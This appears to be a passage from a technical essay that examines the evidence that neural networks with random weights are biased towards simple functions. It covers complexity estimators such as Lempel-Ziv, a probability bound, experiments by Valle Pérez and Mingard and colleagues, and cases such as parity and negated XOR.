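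| CTM | Passed, but very loose | Not applicable to such short strings | Correlation of 0.81 with instruction counts, from the same machines | Not applicable to such short strings | None found |
| BDM | Failed on long strings | None found | Failed on cellular automata, with 3 × 3 blocks | Inconclusive for π | Passed after rescaling (7.2) |
| CTW | Passed | Small error guaranteed for simple Markov sources, no measured test found | None found | None found | Passed (4.1) |
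| Pretrained language models | Passed for K(x given the model) | Within about 3% on random bytes | Passed on average for expression trees | None found | None found |

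## Where the estimates enter the argument for simplicity bias

No estimator passed every test, so it matters how much of the argument for simplicity bias rests on one. The argument has five premises:

1. Networks with random weights compute some functions far more often than others.
2. The functions that come up often are simple.
3. This preference is strong enough to offset the fact that complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.
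4. Among the functions that fit the training data, training finds each one about as often as random weights would.
5. The functions people want networks to learn are simple too.

If all five hold, a network that fits its training data has probably learned a simple function, and that function probably gives correct outputs on new inputs.

Premises 1 and 4 compare probabilities, which researchers can estimate without measuring complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested premise 4 by training networks on 118 of the 128 possible inputs and recording how often training produced each function. They compared these frequencies with probabilities calculated for random weights, and the match became much worse when the calculation assumed smaller weights. Mingard and colleagues found that the same kind of calculation closely matches the results of training on functions of seven inputs. The other three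 premises are about simplicity, so the evidence for them depends on how researchers measure it.

### The probability bound and its constants

Dingle and colleagues derived a bound for maps that turn random inputs into outputs. For a network, the input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, usually K_LZ, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The derivation starts from the true complexity K:

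1. Write a program that contains the map and the size of its input. The program runs the map on every possible input and so finds P(f) for every function.
2. Let the program build a code from these probabilities, which gives f about −log2 P(f) bits.
3. The code word and the program together describe f, so K(f | map) ≤ −log2 P(f) + c. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f | map) + c).

K places no limit on running time, so it doesn't matter that a computer could never run through all 2^64,032 settings of a small network's weights. Researchers introduce the estimator when they replace −K(f | map) + c with −aK̃(f) + b, a step that no theorem justifies. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, the only rigorous result is for the true K, and it holds only when K(f) is large enough.

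The bound assumes that describing the map from weights to outputs takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this holds for networks with many inputs, because the truth table grows much faster than the description of the architecture. It probably doesn't hold at seven inputs, where the truth table has only 128 bits and a program that reads the weights and runs the network may well be longer than that on an ordinary reference computer. In that case the bound is an empirical regularity, but one with a good record, since it also describes RNA folding and a model for pricing financial options.

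The bound also does not imply that networks are biased. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, none of them would violate it. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) therefore lists strong bias as a precondition. Typically, the ratio of the highest output probability to the lowest should exceed the number of outputs.

A rough estimate of the slope a is log2 of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest K̃ among them. For K_LZ and all functions of seven inputs, this gives 128 / 179 ≈ 0.72. Each extra LZ76 phrase adds 7 bits to K_LZ, so it lowers the bound by a factor of about 2^5 = 32. Researchers can fit b to the data or choose it so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* uses both methods for one of its bounds, with a slope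 fixed in advance.

Because a and b are adjustable, the data can't determine absolute complexities. If an estimator gave every function twice its true complexity plus 50 bits, halving a and raising b by 25a would produce the same line. A plot of log P(f) against K_LZ can therefore show that probability falls exponentially as the estimate rises, but it can't confirm any absolute value, such as a complexity of 91 bits for parity. For the same reason, the trend is unharmed by K_LZ exceeding 128 bits for some strings.

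Errors that differ from one function to the next are more serious. If networks favoured a simple function with a high K_LZ, it would appear far above the line. The samples of Valle Pérez and colleagues contain no such points, which is evidence for the second premise. Points far below the line are consistent with the bound.

### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10^8 random settings of the weights for the seven-input network described earlier and plotted the frequency of each function against its K_LZ. All the high-probability functions had low K_LZ, and the line given by the bound followed the upper edge of the points.

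They also ranked the functions by frequency. The function of rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

which is a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, the most common has a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of some 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10^8 can reach only the first six of these. The estimate for the rest is an extrapolation, though a striking one given that nobody tuned the curve. It also puts the bias right at the threshold in the precondition above, since the most probable function is 2^128 times as likely as the least probable.

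Zipf's law also implies that the plot leaves out most random networks. Functions with a probability of at least 10^−8 have ranks up to about 1.1 million, and their probabilities add up to only 16%. So about five in six random networks compute a function too rare to be expected even once in the sample. K_LZ is easy to compute for these functions, but their frequencies are poor estimates of their probabilities. A function that came up once gets an estimated probability of 10^−8, although its true probability may be far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues removed functions that came up only once from the plot.

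Drawing the weights from different distributions hardly changed the shape of the rank curve, but depth made some difference. Going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, most likely because the network could compute more of them. With five or eight hidden layers, the distribution shifted back towards lower complexity.

### What a perceptron does without any estimator

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that a bias exists for a perceptron without a threshold. Let t be the number of n-bit inputs for which the output is 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n.

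The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the four sign patterns give these results:

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |

The proof shows that each sign pattern gives a different t, for any number of inputs and almost any sizes. The sign patterns are equally likely, so the values of t are too.

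Very few functions have an extreme t, so each gets a large share of the probability. For seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128, and the seven perceptron functions with a single 1 share another 1/128. The chance that at least 125 of the 128 outputs agree is 7/128, or 5.5%, compared with about 2 × 10^−33 for a function drawn uniformly at random. Functions whose outputs nearly all agree are simple, because a program or formula only has to list the few exceptions.

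This result needs no estimate of K, but it concerns only the share of ones in the truth table. To look for other kinds of simplicity, the researchers sampled 10^8 perceptrons and plotted the probability of each resulting function against its K_LZ. The points again lay under a sloping upper edge. A network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons showed a stronger bias. The rough rule for the slope predicts this, because the larger network can compute far more functions while the highest K_LZ may be similar.

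### Weak and strong bias in the same network

These experiments don't show whether simplicity bias makes networks generalise, since some other property could be responsible. Mingard and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used networks with seven inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 neurons and tanh activations, in which the bias weakens as the weights get larger. They compared weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8.

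P(K) is the sum of the probabilities of all functions with estimated complexity K. There are roughly 2^K such functions, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat. In random networks with a weight scale of 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so a network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With a weight scale of 8, almost all the probability was on complex functions.

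Small differences in the slope have large effects. If each function had a probability proportional to 2^−0.9K, complex functions of 128 bits would together be about 2^12.8 ≈ 7,000 times as probable as the simplest ones. This explains why the large-weight network does badly although it is still biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produces each of the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the simplest ones still appear too rarely to matter.

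Both networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on them. With a weight scale of 1, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target function. With a weight scale of 8, the network typically found functions more complex than the target, and when the target was simple, it made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than the first network did. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

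K_LZ is used in three ways in this experiment, some more vulnerable to estimation errors than others. One is to rank functions when comparing the two networks. Errors that preserve the order of the functions don't change the result, so the finding that larger weights shift probability towards complex functions is robust.

Whether P(K) is flat depends on the complexity measure's scale as well as how it orders strings. K_LZ stretches the range of the most complex strings, so a distribution that is flat in K_LZ need not be flat in K. The evidence supports an approximate cancellation between the bias and the growth in the number of functions with complexity, although the published paper's abstract claims that the bias "exactly counteracts" this growth.

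The figure of 10^25 depends most on K_LZ. In 10^8 draws with a weight scale of 8, no function came up twice, so the researchers could not measure any single function's probability. Instead, they extended the curves for P(K) and for the number of functions at each K_LZ into regions that no sample reached, then divided the first by the second.

Mingard and colleagues also used P(K) to predict the complexity of the functions that training finds. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples and ε = 0.1, that is 0.12%. For each level of K_LZ, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the result by P(K). After normalisation, the curve matched the complexities found over 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training set sizes. Using one or 50 functions per level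 instead of five made little difference. This calculation uses K_LZ only to sort functions into groups, so the match supports the Bayesian account of training more than it supports K_LZ as an estimate of K.

Another experiment used K_LZ without a network. With 100 training inputs, only 2^28 (about 268 million) functions fit the data, few enough to list. The researchers picked one at random from those with K_LZ up to some limit. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and it grew linearly as the limit rose. So a preference for low K_LZ is enough to generalise on these targets, whatever produces it. Raising the limit barely affected the network with a weight scale of 1, because it rarely chose the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

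Fully connected networks also made more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images when the researchers increased the weight scale or the number of layers. In these experiments they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which is less closely related to K than K_LZ is.

### Whether K_LZ only tracks the share of ones

A truth table with few ones or few zeros has a low K_LZ. Networks might favour such tables, as the theorem about perceptrons proves for the simplest case, and K_LZ would then reflect only that preference.

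This would be enough to produce a sloping plot. A map that picks t at random from 0 to 128 and then places t ones at random would give each constant function a probability of 1/129, the AND of all inputs about 1 in 16,500, and functions with many ones and many zeros almost none. Probability would therefore fall as K_LZ rises. But the function that copies its last input, 0101…, is simple and has 64 ones, so it would share a probability of 1/129 with about 2^124 other functions and would never appear in practice.

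In the perceptron samples, 0101… is among the most probable functions with 64 ones. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* compares functions with the same number of ones, t, and finds a further bias within these groups, in some cases clearly towards lower K_LZ. This bias was weaker with uniformly distributed weights than with Gaussian ones. The theorem about t holds for both distributions, so a perceptron's preference for few or many ones is more robust than its preference for regular patterns, which depends on details such as the weight distribution.

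Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the objection by training a network on target functions with exactly 64 ones. The network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and was trained on 64 examples of each function, drawn with replacement, so it saw about 50 different inputs on average. The error over all 128 inputs still varied considerably, and it rose with K_LZ and with generalisation complexity, which counts how often neighbouring inputs have different outputs. The share of ones cannot explain this variation, because it was the same for every target.

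The test measures how well a network learns a function, not how often random weights produce it, so it supports the argument as a whole more than the bound itself. It also makes up for a weakness in the later experiments, where Mingard and colleagues mostly made targets of various complexities by shuffling a string with a chosen number of ones. A shuffled string with 64 ones almost never has a low K_LZ, so their simple targets nearly all had very few ones or very few zeros. A network can do well on such a target by giving the common answer almost everywhere. The researchers note this bias, and for some of their experiments they built targets by repeating a short block instead.

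### Whether another measure would change the trend

Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar trends with three measures other than K_LZ (see the section on input order). Their scatter plots show that the measures also correlate with one another across the sampled functions. Each measure has its own a and b, but the argument doesn't require these to agree.

Mingard and colleagues did the same for P(K) in their tanh networks, using K_LZ, the entropy of the truth table and the size of the smallest Boolean expression. The three curves differ in detail, but with every measure the large-weight network was much closer to uniform sampling than the network with ordinary weights. Mingard and colleagues add that Bhattamishra and colleagues found a similar bias in transformers and in LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network, using sensitivity, which is the tendency of the output to change when one input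 changes.

The trend is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of Lempel-Ziv parsing. The agreement is weaker evidence about which measure is best, because the functions that random networks produce most often are constant or nearly constant, and these are simple by every measure. Parity and other functions on which the measures disagree are rare in the samples, so they hardly affect the correlations. Even this evidence is missing for MNIST and CIFAR-10, since Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison.

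K_LZ seems to miss some structure that networks can learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues used functions computed by random networks as training targets. A network learned some of these targets better than chance even though they had the maximum K_LZ, but it did no better than chance on truly random functions. They take this to suggest that the network's bias captures a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv does. But the targets came from a network of the same kind, so the learner would favour them to some extent whether or not they have short programs.

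### Simple functions that networks avoid

The bound is an upper limit on probability, so it allows simple functions to be rare, and some are. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on functions of five binary inputs, whose truth tables have 32 bits, using 16 of the 32 entries as training examples. The table lists three of their targets. The K_LZ values and the columns after them were calculated by hand, with 5 bits per phrase at this length. The gate count allows any two-input gate.

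| Function | String | K_LZ | One-bit flips that change the output | Gates needed | Result with ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of input 4 | 0011 × 8 | 20 | 20% | 0 | Learned |
| Negated XOR of inputs 4 and 5 | 1001 × 8 | 20 | 40% | 1 | Learned poorly |
| Parity | 01101001… | 45 | 100% | 4 | Worse than chance |

The copy and the negated XOR have the same K_LZ, and both have very short programs. Yet the negated XOR never appeared in 10^8 random networks, so its probability is below about 3 × 10^−8, with 95% confidence. The highest K_LZ at this length is roughly 55, which gives a slope of about 0.58. With b = 0, the bound at a K_LZ of 20 is a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so the function's probability is at least four orders of magnitude below the bound.

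The negated XOR's absence from the sample does not show that it is rarer than a typical function. There are 2^32 Boolean functions of five inputs, so the average probability is 2.3 × 10^−10. The negated XOR could be 100 times as common as that and still not appear.

Mingard and colleagues connect such cases to a result about the inputs of a map. Suppose the weights take N bits, so that 2^N × P(f) settings produce f. To describe one of these settings, a program can name f and then give the setting's position in the list, so

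K(weights) ≤ K(f) + N + log2 P(f) + c

If P(f) is 2^s times smaller than the bound 2^−K(f), then every setting that produces f has a complexity of at most N − s + c bits. Fewer than 2^(N−s+c+1) settings are that simple, so all such functions together have a probability of less than 2^(1−s+c). Ignoring the constant c, functions that lie 13 bits or more below the bound have a combined probability of less than 1 in 4,000. There can be many simple functions far below the bound, but networks rarely produce any of them. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* treats an abundance of simple, improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias, since Levin's theorem rules them out for universal computers.

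The bound still holds under this reply, but less follows from it. It supports the claim that the functions networks favour are simple. Explaining why networks generalise also requires that they favour the target function, which they may not do even when it is simple. For example, the negated XOR has a program about as short as the copying function's, but the network did much worse on it.

Parity is harder to interpret because it is simple by K but complex by K_LZ. Its string is the beginning of the Thue-Morse sequence, which a short program can build by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending the negation of everything so far. But K_LZ puts parity near the top of the scale for five inputs. The network's failure on parity is therefore what simplicity bias predicts if complexity is measured by K_LZ, but if it is measured by K, parity is another simple function that the network avoids.

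With more data, the network can learn functions it otherwise tends to avoid. When trained on 100 of the 128 possible inputs to a seven-bit function, it learned both parity and the function whose outputs are 1001 repeated 32 times. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the relatively large training set may be part of the reason.

### Smoothness and circuit size

The table suggests that K may be the wrong notion of simplicity for networks. Smoothness (the tendency of similar inputs to have the same output) and the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function both rank the three functions correctly.

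Smoothness has direct support in work by De Palma and colleagues, which Mingard and colleagues cite. It showed that very wide random networks compute functions much less sensitive to input changes than random functions are. Smoothness also has an advantage over K_LZ because, like a function's probability in a fully connected network, it does not depend on how the inputs are named.

But smoothness cannot fully explain the bias. Consider functions of seven inputs that output 1 only for nine scattered inputs, no two of which differ in only one bit. Of the 448 pairs of neighbouring inputs, 63 have different outputs. For a function that copies one input the number is 64, so the two kinds are almost equally smooth. There are only seven copying functions but trillions of scattered ones, so the scattered ones must have an average probability below one in a trillion. K does distinguish the two kinds,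 because by counting, most scattered functions need programs of about 40 bits, while the copying functions need only a few bits beyond a fixed constant.

One reason to use circuit size is that a network is itself a circuit and performs a fixed number of operations, whereas K ignores running time. Mingard and colleagues mention a related measure, Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

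Circuit size depends on which gates one allows, much as K depends on the choice of computer. Parity of seven inputs needs only six XOR gates, but written as an OR of ANDs it is as complex as a function can be. The OR-of-ANDs measure fits the behaviour of networks better, but choosing the gates to fit that behaviour would make the measure circular.

K, smoothness and circuit size are less opposed than they seem. Small circuits have short descriptions, so a network that favoured them would also favour functions of low K. For example, the six-gate parity circuit takes about 72 bits to describe, because each gate needs about 12, four for its type and four for each of its two inputs. More generally, the derivation of the bound shows that the functions favoured by a simple, strongly biased map have short descriptions, because one can describe them by running the map and looking up the most probable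 outputs. This is true whether the bias is towards smooth functions, small circuits or some other property.

All of these accounts predict that probability falls as K_LZ rises, so a plot showing this cannot distinguish between them. A test would need functions on which the accounts disagree, such as the negated XOR and parity, and a sample of random weights contains few of those. The choice between accounts matters for the fifth premise. Practical targets such as the correct labels for photographs may have low K, but networks will generalise well on them only if they are also simple in the sense that networks are biased towards.
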